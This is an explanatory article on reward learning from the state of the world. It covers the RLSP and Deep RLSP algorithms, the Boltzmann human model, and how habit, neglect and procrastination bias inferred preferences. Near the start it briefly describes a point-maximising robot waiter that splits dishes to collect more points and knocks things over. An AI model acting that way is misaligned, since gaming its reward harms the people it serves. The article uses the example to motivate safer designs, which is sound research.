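# Human suboptimality, habit and neglect when preferences are inferred from the physical world

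## Why the state of a place tells something about what people want

Preference inference from the state of the world is a way for a machine to estimate what people want from how they have left their surroundings. It belongs to reward learning, the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer people's goals from evidence so that programmers do not have to write them all down. The evidence is usually something a person does in front of the machine, such as demonstrating a task, but this method uses the state of a room, house or workplace when the machine first arrives.

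*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Alice asks her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. A robot programmed only to reach the door would walk straight through the vase. But Alice has been living in the room, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't mind whether it broke, she would probably have knocked it over by now, and if she wanted it broken, it would be in pieces. Most likely she has been walking around it, and the robot should do the same. The state of the room isn't evidence of whether Alice likes walking on carpets, because the room would look the same either way.

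This kind of evidence takes no extra human effort. Demonstrations, ratings and side-by-side comparisons all take up somebody's time, whereas Alice kept the vase intact in the course of living there before the robot arrived. The evidence also covers wishes that nobody thinks to state. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns one point for every dish it serves. Such a robot might trail oil over the furniture, knock over the wine cabinet, go on serving through a power cut, or split each dish into several smaller ones to collect more points. Designers forget to rule these things out because there are so many of them, and because people are used to having such wishes satisfied already. A clean dining room with an upright wine cabinet is evidence of some of these wishes, though not of the wish that dishes be left unsplit.

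A cruder remedy would be to penalise the robot for any change it makes. That would save the vase, but it would also discourage changes people want. A robot sent for coffee might go out and buy a cup to avoid disturbing the water and the coffee machine. Inference from the state of the room can distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, and it can also suggest jobs to do. If a basket of apples stands beside an apple tree, somebody put effort into filling it and presumably wants apples picked. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe people as constantly leaking such information, and give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance.

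People make such inferences from rooms themselves. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review experiments in which even young children look at a picture of a dresser with some drawers open and others shut, and infer whether someone was searching and how well they knew where to look. The most precise test is *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), in which 40 participants saw 23 plans of a small room containing a pile of cookie crumbs. They judged which of three corners the person had been heading for and, if there were several doors, which one the person had used. A computer model that assumed efficient walking, and weighed each explanation by how probable it made the crumbs' position, closely matched the average judgements (a correlation of 0.94). This is good evidence that people can reason backwards from efficient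 behaviour, but the experimenters had told participants that everyone in these rooms walks directly to a goal, so the study did not test whether people actually live efficiently. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models of that time, including GPT-4o, expected people to choose more rationally than they did in a large dataset of human decisions, and that people tend to make the same error when they interpret one another.

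Even if Alice is perfectly efficient, the method works only where her actions made a difference. If the vase stands in a corner she never had reason to approach, its survival is weak evidence that she values it. Everyone wants oxygen in the air, but studying Alice's actions would not reveal this, because the oxygen was there without her help.

### States, rewards and reasoning backwards

Researchers describe such situations with four ingredients. A *state* is a full description of the place at one moment, including where Alice is standing, whether the vase is whole, and how many apples are in the basket. An *action* is something she can do next, such as stepping left. *Transition rules* give the probability of each possible next state after she acts. For instance, stepping onto the vase's square breaks the vase. The *reward function* gives each state a numerical score that represents what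 she wants. In its simplest form, it counts features of the state, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds the results; θ denotes the weights. If a broken vase has weight −3 and an apple in the basket has weight 1, then a room with one broken vase and two apples scores −1.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from behaviour, or from the traces it leaves, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. More than one reward function always fits. For example, adding ten points to every state in Alice's room would not change what she does over a fixed stretch of time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) takes it as settled that IRL cannot recover the exact reward function. The paper also notes that IRL still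 assumes the person is approximately optimal, and calls this a big limitation.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because behaviour is evidence about wishes only if wishes influence behaviour in a known way. The assumed rule that links the two is the *human model*. The simplest candidate is a person who always takes the best action, but a single slip would then refute every sensible hypothesis about what that person wants. The usual choice is therefore *Boltzmann rationality*, a noisy rule under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

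P(action *a* in state *s*) = exp(β · Q(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β · Q(*s*, *a′*))

Q, the value of an action, is the total reward Alice can expect from taking it. The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions open to her. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly she favours actions with higher Q.

Suppose that reaching the door is worth 10 to Alice, that the time lost walking around the vase subtracts 1, and that breaking the vase subtracts 3. Going around then has value 9 and going straight has value 7. With β = 1, she goes around with probability e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁷), or about 88%. With β = 3, the probability is above 99%, and with β = 0, it is 50%. If Alice doesn't mind breaking the vase, going straight is worth the full 10, so with β = 1 she goes around only 27% of the time. With β = 1, the probability that the vase is still whole after ten crossings is 28% if she cares about it and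 about two in a million if she doesn't. A robot that initially considered both equally likely and then found the vase whole would be almost certain that she cares about it.

All of that certainty comes from the human model. With β = 0 both Alices leave the vase whole with the same probability, 1 in 1,024, and the robot learns nothing. The *near-optimality assumption*, that people did roughly the best they could by their own reward function, is what turns a room into evidence. (A robot that sees only the room must also consider every past that could have led to it, which is the job of the algorithm in the next section.)

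### One untidy kitchen

Economists had an older and stronger version of this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes their perfectly rational chooser as someone who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best option. Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that no organism can do this. Even in chess, calculating the best move would mean examining more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and Simon saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier. His alternative was *bounded rationality*, which his dictionary article *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines as rational choice that allows for the chooser's "limitations of both knowledge and computational capacity". One way of choosing within these limits is *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets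 a preset standard.

The Boltzmann formula is related to satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough result. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming a person whose choices fall, on average, within a fixed distance of the best possible reward; the larger the distance, the lower the β. But the derivation includes only the good-enough result and leaves out how the person reaches it. Someone who stops at the first acceptable option will keep ending up with whatever comes first, so their errors will be biased toward early options.

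Alice's kitchen shows several systematic errors, one of which is *neglect*. Grease has built up on top of the extractor hood, which is above her eye level, and she hasn't thought about it for a year. She might not mind the grease, or she might be appalled if she stood on a chair and saw it. The hood would look the same in both cases.

A woman keeps her heaviest pans in the highest cupboard. She put them there on moving day, when boxes were blocking the lower one, and six years later she still reaches up for them, although the lower cupboard is now half empty. She reaches for the old place out of *habit*, and she leaves the pans there out of *inertia*, which means keeping what exists when something better is available.

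Alice also has a cupboard door hanging by one hinge, but in this case she knows exactly what she wants done about it. She has bought the screws and left them on the windowsill, and every Saturday she puts the repair off until the next. Her *procrastination* has left the door in the same state as indifference would have, so the screws are the only visible sign that she wants it fixed.

Dirty plates are stacked by the sink because of Alice's *false belief* that the dishwasher is broken, when it has only tripped a fuse. Her fridge has three open jars of mustard because of *limited planning*, since she shops for tonight's dinner without thinking about what is left from last week. Her new coffee machine has been in three places in two weeks because she is still finding out where she likes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a similar example of a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering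 a taste for thrillers. Anyone who observes partway through this process sees choices that don't yet reflect a settled preference.

The state of a place also reflects *outside constraints*. The worktop is cracked and Alice can't afford a new one. The bicycle chain on the table belongs to her flatmate. Neither is a failing of hers, and she may be doing the best anyone could in her circumstances. A robot that took the crack and the chain as her preferences would be crediting her with options she never had. Jeon and colleagues point out that an observer who has to guess which options a person was choosing from can guess wrong, and will then infer the wrong reward. With several occupants, the robot also has to work out who did what. *Who went fishing?* opens with a shared kitchen as an example of how people infer this, and reports an experiment in which participants were also told how much blame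 each member of a group had received, a clue that a robot looking at a bicycle chain doesn't have.

A robot that assumes Alice acts near-optimally would conclude from all this that she likes her pans high up and her plates by the sink, and that she doesn't care about doors or worktops. Shah and Krasheninnikov acknowledge that if Alice has a messy room, the reward function their method infers will not favour cleanliness. By contrast, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people who see a messy room tend to call its owner disorganised. That is a judgement about how she runs the place, and it leaves open how she would like it to be. But human visitors can't always identify the cause either, and couldn't tell from the door alone whether Alice lacked attention, money or time.

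### Why random noise does not cover these cases

The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes, but it treats them as independent, so it may not account for an untidy kitchen. Under the formula, what Alice did yesterday affects today's choice only through the state it left behind. Some of her behaviour may be like that. If she hangs the dishcloth on the oven door most days and over the tap on others, we can infer which she prefers from a month of observation, and more reliably from two.

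People can repeat the same suboptimal choice out of habit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the person's goal is known, the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B on day five, whereas most people would bet on A. This example holds the reward function fixed. In IRL the reward function is unknown, so repeatedly choosing A becomes evidence that the person likes route A.

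A model can predict a person's behavior accurately and still be wrong about what that person values. One example, from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses the same concern in language models. To keep systematic errors out of the estimated preferences, it uses separate parameters for not only random lapses but also discounting the future, planning only one step ahead and repeating the previous action.

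In the pans example, the error grows fast. Suppose the robot compares two hypotheses, one in which Alice values the low cupboard 1 point above the high one and one in which she values it 1 point below, and treats every day as a new choice between leaving the pans and moving them. With β = 1, the probability that she leaves them in the high cupboard each day is 27% under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second. Each day the pans stay there multiplies the odds in favour of the high cupboard by about 2.7, and after thirty days the odds are roughly ten trillion to one. Alice made a single decision, on moving day, with boxes in the way, but the robot has counted it thirty times. Assuming a less rational Alice doesn't help much, because with β = 0.1 the robot still reaches the same false certainty in three hundred days.

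## Inferring a reward by simulating the past

The calculation about the pans assumed that the robot knew where they had been every day for a month. A robot that has just arrived sees one cupboard on one day and has to infer where the pans were on the earlier days. In 2019 Shah and colleagues published *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), an algorithm for this problem. It searches for the reward function that would have made the observed room a likely result of Alice's behaviour.

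Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of an elaborate house of cards, which any visitor knows not to knock down because somebody must have put a lot of effort into it. RLSP expresses this inference in probabilities. As Shah and Krasheninnikov explain, a state that takes effort will not come about under most reward functions, so finding it is evidence for the few that reward the effort. A state that comes about by itself, such as a dusty vase, fits most reward functions and so provides little evidence for any of them.

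### From a room to its possible pasts

Suppose the robot arrives at time 0, after Alice has been acting for T steps, where T is the *planning horizon*. A *past* is a complete list of the states she was in and the actions she took, ending in the observed state, s₀. The robot knows the transition rules, so it can discard impossible pasts. For example, if the vase is whole now and vases don't mend themselves, the robot can discard every past in which Alice broke it.

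Many pasts remain, and the robot adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over pasts ending in s₀ of [ p(start) × Π π(*a* | *s*, θ) × Π P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) ]

Here p(start) is the probability of the state in which Alice began, π is her *policy* (the probability of each action in each state), and P stands for the transition rules. The weights θ appear only in the policy, so this is where the human model comes in: RLSP assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, with β fixed at 1. It takes her policy from Maximum Causal Entropy IRL, a method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010 for learning from full demonstrations. The policy comes from three equations, known as the *soft Bellman equations*, which the robot solves backwards from time 0:

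Qₜ(*s*, *a*) = θ · f(*s*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × Vₜ₊₁(*s′*)

Vₜ(*s*) = ln Σ exp(Qₜ(*s*, *a*))

πₜ(*a* | *s*) = exp(Qₜ(*s*, *a*) − Vₜ(*s*))

The reward of a state *s* is θ · f(*s*), where f(*s*) is the state's features. The Q of an action is the reward of the present state plus the value V of the states the action is likely to lead to. V is a "soft" maximum of the available Qs, slightly higher than the largest. If Alice can walk around the vase (Q = 9) or through it (Q = 7), V is about 9.13, and the probability that she walks around it is exp(9 − 9.13), or 88%, as before. After time 0, V is zero.

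This Alice makes only one kind of mistake. She knows the transition rules, plans to the end of the horizon, and correctly accounts for her own future slips. A false belief that the dishwasher was broken, for example, could never be her reason for stacking plates by the sink.

A basket of apples shows the whole calculation. Suppose Alice started with an empty basket and had three steps, and at each step she either added one apple or rested. The robot finds two apples, so she must have rested once, which leaves three possible pasts. Let θ be the reward for each apple at each step it spends in the basket. An apple picked in the first step counts three times, so with θ = 1 the equations give her a 95% probability of picking in the first step, 88% in the second and 73% in the third. The past in which she rested last has a probability of 23%, the one in which she rested second 8%, and the one in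 which she rested first 3%. The total probability of finding two apples is therefore 34%. With θ = 0 the total is 37.5%, with θ = −1 it is 5%, and it is highest, at 45%, when θ is about 0.4.

The robot concludes that Alice likes apples mildly. The one idle step keeps the estimate low, since someone who badly wanted apples would hardly ever have rested. If she rested because the phone rang, the robot has mistaken an interruption for a lack of interest. Had it found three apples, the probability would have kept rising as θ increased, so the estimate would have been infinite. In their tests, Shah and colleagues gave the robot a prior belief that weights are probably close to zero, which keeps such estimates finite.

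### Adjusting the weights

With many features the robot can't try every combination of weights. RLSP starts from a guess and repeatedly moves θ in the direction that makes the observed room more probable. That direction is the gradient:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over pasts of [ p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past | θ) ]

Each past contributes the adjustment that ordinary IRL would make if Alice had demonstrated that past in front of the robot. Its weight in the sum is its probability, given the room and the current guess. When actions have certain outcomes, the adjustment for one past is simple: take the total of each feature in that past, and subtract the total that Alice would be expected to collect from the same starting point if the current θ were right. (Where chance plays a part, another term corrects for outcomes that she couldn't have foreseen.)

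In the basket example, the three pasts have apple totals of 5, 4 and 3. At θ = 0 they are equally probable, so their average is 4. A person acting at random would be expected to collect only 3, so θ goes up. At θ = 1 the weighted average is 4.6 and the expected total is 5.4, so θ goes back down. The two are equal when θ is about 0.4.

The near-optimality assumption affects both sides of this subtraction. It gives more weight to pasts in which Alice acted purposefully. At θ = 1, for example, the past in which she rested last gets two thirds of the weight. The assumption also means that she is compared with what a nearly optimal person would have achieved. Any shortfall, whatever its cause, lowers the estimate of how much she cares.

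Computing the sum one past at a time would be infeasible, because five possible actions over twenty steps already give about 95 trillion sequences. RLSP uses dynamic programming instead. Pasts that pass through the same state at the same time have the same possible continuations, so RLSP can keep running totals for each state at each step. This is manageable as long as there are few enough states to list.

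RLSP returns a single best estimate of the weights θ. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole range of plausible weights, but it was slower and noisier in their first trials and they did not pursue it. They note that a robot with the full range could identify which of Alice's preferences it was unsure about and ask her.

Jeon and colleagues give a simpler formula for the same evidence, which treats the state of the room as an *implicit choice*. Alice has in effect picked this room from all the states it could have been in, with a probability that rises exponentially with the average reward of the pasts leading to it. The average counts every such past equally, however clumsy. With β = 1, the best estimate in the basket example falls from about 0.4 to about 0.2, mostly because the formula ignores that there are three ways to end up with two apples and only one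 way to end up with three. Demonstrations, corrections and rooms all take the same mathematical form, which makes them easier to combine. But the formula still treats Alice as nearly optimal, applying that assumption to the finished room instead of to each of her steps.

### Tests in small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in *gridworlds*, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. The robot receives an instruction that leaves out something Alice cares about. It adds the reward inferred from the room to the instructed reward, using a factor λ to balance the two, and the experimenters score its behaviour by Alice's true reward. Without the instruction, the robot would usually do nothing, because the room it starts in is likely to score best under the inferred reward.

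They compared RLSP with a robot that follows the instruction literally and with two methods that penalise side effects. A *deviation penalty* discourages any change in the features of the room. *Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, discourages actions that make states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

| Test | Instruction only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
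|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instruction | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

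The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Under the deviation penalty, the robot broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP put a negative weight on broken trains and none on the train's position, which didn't help explain the state of the room. In the apple test, the robot was given no instruction and had to infer that it should pick apples from seeing two apples in a basket. Neither penalty could lead it to do this, because a penalty can only discourage behavior.

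In the battery test, a train stops after ten steps without a new battery. One of the two spare batteries was gone, and the train was running. RLSP correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she disliked batteries, because either preference would have left the room in almost the same state. The mistake did no harm here, since the robot could only put batteries in the train. A robot that could also throw them away might well have done so. RLSP made smaller errors of this kind in the other rooms, such as inferring that Alice slightly liked carpets, which lay on most of the routes she could have taken to the door.

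RLSP failed when the vase stood far from Alice's path. The robot had been given her starting position in the bottom left corner, and no sensible route from there to her goal passed the vase. The intact vase was therefore almost no evidence of whether she minded breaking it, and the robot walked straight through it.

That result depended on knowing where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues reran the tests with a robot that considered every starting state equally likely, it went around the vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have broken the vase, so its survival now counted as evidence that she cared about it. They say the uncertainty kept the robot from *overfitting*, or fitting its conclusions too closely to the few pasts that the known start allowed. But the robot got the right answer by considering journeys that Alice hadn't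 made, and it would have drawn the same conclusion from the same room if she had been indifferent to the far-away vase.

Uncertainty had mixed effects elsewhere. RLSP no longer inferred a mistaken liking for carpets, but the penalty on broken vases in the original room weakened because Alice had no chance to break one in many of the added pasts. Apples also got a smaller weight, since some might have been in the basket from the beginning. RLSP still behaved well in all the rooms. These are good results for a first demonstration, but none of the rooms contained a habit, a false belief or a repair that Alice kept putting off.

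### Running the past backwards in larger worlds

Dynamic programming needs a list of states, and no such list exists for a real kitchen or a simulated animal with moving joints. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with samples. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, starts at the observed state and works backwards. A neural network called the *inverse policy* predicts which action came just before, and another, the *inverse dynamics model*, predicts which state that action was taken from. The algorithm alternates between the two to produce a plausible past. Both networks learn from simulated behaviour, where the previous step is recorded.

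Deep RLSP then runs forwards from the beginning of each imagined past, using the policy that suits the current θ, and compares the two sets of features. If the current θ implies that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward run will break it, but the backward run can't, because it has to end in a room where the vase is whole. This difference lowers the reward for broken vases. The forward policy is trained with *soft actor-critic*, a method designed to produce Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and the inverse policy learns from the forward policy's behaviour. The assumption that Alice acts near-optimally therefore affects both the imagined pasts and the forward runs that the algorithm compares them with.

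The features are also learned. An *encoder* turns each state into thirty numbers, and it is trained together with a second network that reconstructs the state from those numbers. The reward is still a weighted sum of the numbers. Lindner and colleagues didn't use a neural network to learn the whole reward function, because one state contains too little information. Such a network could explain the evidence perfectly by assigning a reward of one to the observed state and zero to every other state.

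The backward simulation loses some information about where the person began. If we meet Alice coming out of San Francisco airport, we should imagine a different flight depending on whether she started in New York or Tokyo. Deep RLSP trains its inverse models on varied data and loses this distinction, but it also depends less on the assumed planning horizon. It starts by simulating pasts one step long and extends them to ten. Results got worse with thirty steps, probably because small errors in the inverse dynamics model accumulated.

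When Lindner and colleagues supplied the original features, Deep RLSP matched RLSP in the gridworlds. They then moved to MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the tasks were to balance a pendulum, make a cheetah-like figure run forwards or backwards, and make a one-legged figure hop. They trained a policy on the true reward, took a few states from its behaviour, and gave only those states to Deep RLSP. They compared it with three other methods. *AverageFeatures* ignored the past and rewarded any state that resembled the average of the observed ones. *Waypoints* ignored the past too, but rewarded closeness to any one of the observed states. GAIL, an established method for imitating behaviour, also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed. These are the average scores with ten observed states:

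| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −10 | −296 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −80 | −283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 58 | 813 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 709 | 784 |

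Deep RLSP clearly recovered something about most of these tasks. But each score is an average of only three runs, and the large spread on the pendulum suggests that one run balanced it and the other two failed. It's also awkward that AverageFeatures did so well without simulating any past, especially on running backwards. This is probably because a MuJoCo state, unlike a photograph of a kitchen, includes the speed of every moving part, so one snapshot of a running cheetah shows that it is running. In the gridworlds, where the history mattered more, AverageFeatures failed several tests, and in the battery room it wrongly inferred that the robot should save the batteries.

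The best evidence for simulating the past comes from behaviour that is harder to describe. Lindner and colleagues used a separate algorithm to generate two unusual skills for the cheetah, balancing on its front leg and making big leaps. Deep RLSP learned a rough version of the balancing from a single state, although the cheetah sometimes fell over, and it reproduced the leaps fairly closely from fifty states. AverageFeatures did not come close to either skill. These judgements come from watching videos, because an attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive. The inferred rewards could guide imitation, but it was not safe to optimise them heavily. When the experimenters trained new policies on them for longer, the results got worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall or do forward flips.

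These experiments did not test human failings. The observed states came from policies trained on the true reward, so the behaviour was close to optimal by construction. Lindner and Shah also point out that the "human" and the "robot" were the same simulated body, which allowed the robot to copy the inferred behaviour directly. A household robot has a different body from Alice's, so even after inferring how she arranges her pans, it would still need to work out how to lift them.

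Little work from 2025 or 2026 builds directly on either algorithm, and the closest recent papers address related problems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that people who are still learning act near-optimally, but their method needs a full record of what the person did. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) reconstructs recent human actions from heat and ultraviolet traces combined with ordinary images. It does not infer motives, though such traces could help a robot rule out some of the pasts that RLSP has to consider. In research on tidying robots, *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating the existing arrangement as entirely reliable.

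### What the robot has to know already

The robot can infer so much from a single state only because it starts with correct transition rules, which let it tell what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Without them it could only look for patterns, and since most cliffs have no warning signs, it might conclude that people want cliffs without signs. The robot can't learn these rules from one state. Lindner and colleagues had a simulator that supplied the forward rules, and they still found it hard to train good enough inverse models. When they also learned the forward rules instead of using the simulator, the resulting behaviour worked in the learned model but not in the actual environment.

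The robot also needs features that describe the room in terms Alice would care about. If it records the number of vases but not whether they are broken, it cannot learn that she wants them whole by reasoning about the past.

Both algorithms assume that one person shaped the room. In a shared kitchen, people have to work around each other, and an arrangement that nobody likes may be the only one they could all accept. Lindner and colleagues expect that such settings will need new algorithms. The weights θ are also the same at every step, so the algorithms can't represent an Alice who used to love mustard but no longer does, and would have to treat the three jars in her fridge as evidence of a single, lasting taste.

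A less obvious assumption is that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. In the soft Bellman equations, nothing after that moment, time 0, has any value. Suppose the robot is delivered the day before she moves house, when her living room is full of packed boxes. The model gives no value to the move, so the robot may infer that she enjoys living among boxes. It can make this error even though Alice is behaving perfectly sensibly. Rohin Shah, who led the work on RLSP, regards the assumption as a mistake carried over from Maximum Causal Entropy IRL, where it does less harm because the robot sees a whole demonstration. A model in which Alice keeps acting after the robot arrives would at least allow the right explanation.

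Human failings are harder to accommodate. Lindner and colleagues accept that a messy room is a problem for Deep RLSP too, as when Bob is too busy to clean his. Shah draws a more general conclusion: without a good model of human mistakes, a machine that learns from people can't exceed human performance. Shah therefore sees the inferred reward mainly as evidence about what a robot should leave alone, and doesn't propose using it as the robot's overall goal. That is sensible advice for the vase, but it means that if a visitor moved the pans to the lower cupboard, the robot would try to put them back.

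## Neglect: what an uncared-for object does and does not show

Rohin Shah uses a dusty vase to show how a gap in a robot's knowledge can mislead it. The robot can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, so it assumes that somebody put effort into making the vase dusty. It infers that Alice wants a dusty vase, just as it infers from a basket of apples that she wants apples.

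To avoid this error the robot only needs to learn a fact about dust, and Shah expects powerful AI systems to know such facts. But the robot can still make a second mistake. If wiping the vase takes a minute and Alice has lived with it for a year without doing so, the robot concludes that she doesn't care, because someone who wanted a clean vase and acted nearly optimally would have wiped it. The robot may be right. But the vase stands on a high shelf in the hall, and she may never have looked at it. In that case the dust is a result of neglect, like the grease on her extractor hood, and it would be there even if she would prefer the vase clean.

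### Chances that Alice never noticed

The robot's confidence in this conclusion depends on how many chances it assumes she had. In RLSP this number comes from the planning horizon T. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong T by varying the value the algorithm assumed. They let the robot act for a fixed time and scored its behaviour by Alice's true reward. The robot treated every starting state as equally likely, because with a known start the algorithm often detected that Alice couldn't have produced the observed room in the assumed number of steps.

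When the assumed T was too small, the robot learned little, because one or two steps could have served many different goals. When it was too large, the robot still learned what to avoid, because a vase that has survived a hundred steps is better evidence that Alice is careful with it than one that has survived ten. But the robot got worse at learning what to do. If Alice has put only two apples in the basket in 100 steps, she can't have wanted apples much, since she had time to pick far more. In the battery room, only one battery had been used and the train was still running, so Alice must have waited until the 98th of her 100 steps to put it in. Hardly any reward function would explain that, and the robot's performance fell.

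In the basket example from the previous section, one extra step is enough to make the inferred goal disappear. When Alice had three steps to pick the two apples, the best estimate of her reward per apple was about 0.4. With four steps the estimate is exactly zero, and with five or more it is negative, so the robot would conclude that she wants fewer apples. This is because someone who didn't care would have picked an apple on about half of the steps.

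Shah and colleagues found that even with a badly wrong T, the robot did about as well as if it had ignored the room and followed its instructions. They caution that this may be true only of their gridworlds. They worry most about a T that is too small, because people in real houses follow long plans and a robot may see only part of one.

The inferred prohibitions did well in this test partly because Alice did care about the vase. Suppose she doesn't care, and has crossed the room only once. With the probabilities from the first section, one crossing favours caring by about 3 to 1. A robot that wrongly believed she had crossed ten times would put the odds that she cares at about 140,000 to 1. It would be almost certain of a false belief, but the only harm would be a slightly longer walk around a vase nobody cares about.

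In a real house, the robot could know exactly how long Alice has lived there and still overestimate how many opportunities she had to clean the vase. She may have thought about the hall shelf only twice in six years. RLSP assumes she chooses with the whole house in mind at every step, so it counts the time she spent thinking about other things as time when she decided not to dust.

### How much a dusty vase should count

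A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to care or not care about a clean vase. If she cares, the probability that the robot finds it dusty is 0.05. If she doesn't, the probability is 0.9. After seeing the dust, the robot's probability that she cares is

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

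Now suppose there is a 0.6 chance that Alice has never paid any attention to the vase, in which case it gets dusty with probability 0.9 whether she cares or not. If she cares, the probability of dust is now

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

If she doesn't care, it is still 0.9. The probability that she cares, given the dust, rises from about 0.05 to about 0.38. The same change has a smaller effect on what the robot learns from a clean vase:

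| | No allowance for neglect | 60% chance that she never attended to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dusty vase: odds against her caring | 18 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Dusty vase: probability that she cares | 5% | 38% |
| Clean vase: odds in favour of her caring | 9.5 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Clean vase: probability that she cares | 90% | 81% |

Neglect explains a dusty vase much better than a clean one, so once the robot allows for neglect, dust is almost worthless as evidence, while cleanliness still counts for something. Even a 10% chance that she never attended to the vase reduces the odds given by dust from 18 to 1 to under 7 to 1. The odds given by a clean vase barely change, falling from 9.5 to 1 to about 8.7 to 1.

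The difference grows if the robot keeps watching. Suppose it checks the vase every week for ten weeks, with the same probabilities applying afresh each week, and always finds dust. If it multiplied the ten weekly odds of 1.6 to 1 together, it would get about 115 to 1 against her caring, the same overcounting as with the pans. The correct odds are about 1.7 to 1 and would never go much higher, because the dust is also consistent with a woman who cares but hasn't noticed. Ten clean weeks would favour caring by more than two billion to one.

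This inference depends on the vase getting dirty when nobody looks after it. In a sealed glass cabinet, the vase would stay clean without care, so its cleanliness would show nothing about Alice, like the intact vase far from her path in the RLSP tests. Damage to the vase in the cabinet would be informative to the robot, since somebody would have had to open the door to cause it. The inference would also fail if a cleaner wiped every surface on Thursdays, because the vase would then be clean whether Alice cared or not.

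Attention can also depend on how much she cares. The calculation assumed a 60% chance that she overlooked the vase even if its condition mattered to her. That may be reasonable for a vase on a high shelf in the hall, but less so for one on the desk where she works every day, or one that her grandmother left her. If the chance of overlooking a vase she cared about were only 10%, dust would again be fairly good evidence of indifference. Researchers have built formal models of attention that could supply such numbers, and the room can sometimes provide evidence too. If somebody has wiped the shelf around the vase and left the vase dusty, it is hard to believe that nobody noticed it.

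### Smoke alarms that don't work

Smoke alarms show how often people neglect things that matter to them, because almost everyone wants to wake up in time to escape a fire. Interviewers visited 1,060 American households and tested 1,314 alarms for the *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), sponsored by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Ninety percent of the households called it "extremely necessary" to have a smoke alarm. But of those with smoke alarms, 33% never tested them, and only 7% tested them monthly, as safety advice recommends. Thirteen percent of the alarms failed at first because the battery was missing or needed replacing, and another 9% didn't work even after the interviewers tried to fix them. An estimated 15% of households had alarms but none that worked.

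Only 10% of households rated smoke alarms as less than extremely necessary, so at least a fifth of all households must both give them the top rating and never test them. By the same arithmetic, at least one household in twenty gave the top rating and had no working alarm of any kind. Some respondents may have exaggerated to please a visitor who had come to test their alarms, but they didn't give everything the top rating, since only 66% of households called carbon monoxide alarms extremely necessary.

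False beliefs explain part of the problem. Of the households that thought all their alarms were working, 16% were wrong about at least one. Someone who believes the battery is fine has no reason to change it. But pressing the test button would have corrected most of these beliefs in a few seconds, so the false belief often results from neglect too.

Wired smoke alarms need less attention than battery-powered ones, and they work more often. The National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that wired alarms operated in 94% of fires large enough to trigger them, and battery-powered alarms in 81%. The comparison is imperfect because homes with wired alarms may differ in other ways, such as being newer. Still, it seems unlikely that people with wired alarms want to survive a fire so much more than other people do. A more plausible explanation is that many battery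 alarms stop working when people forget about them.

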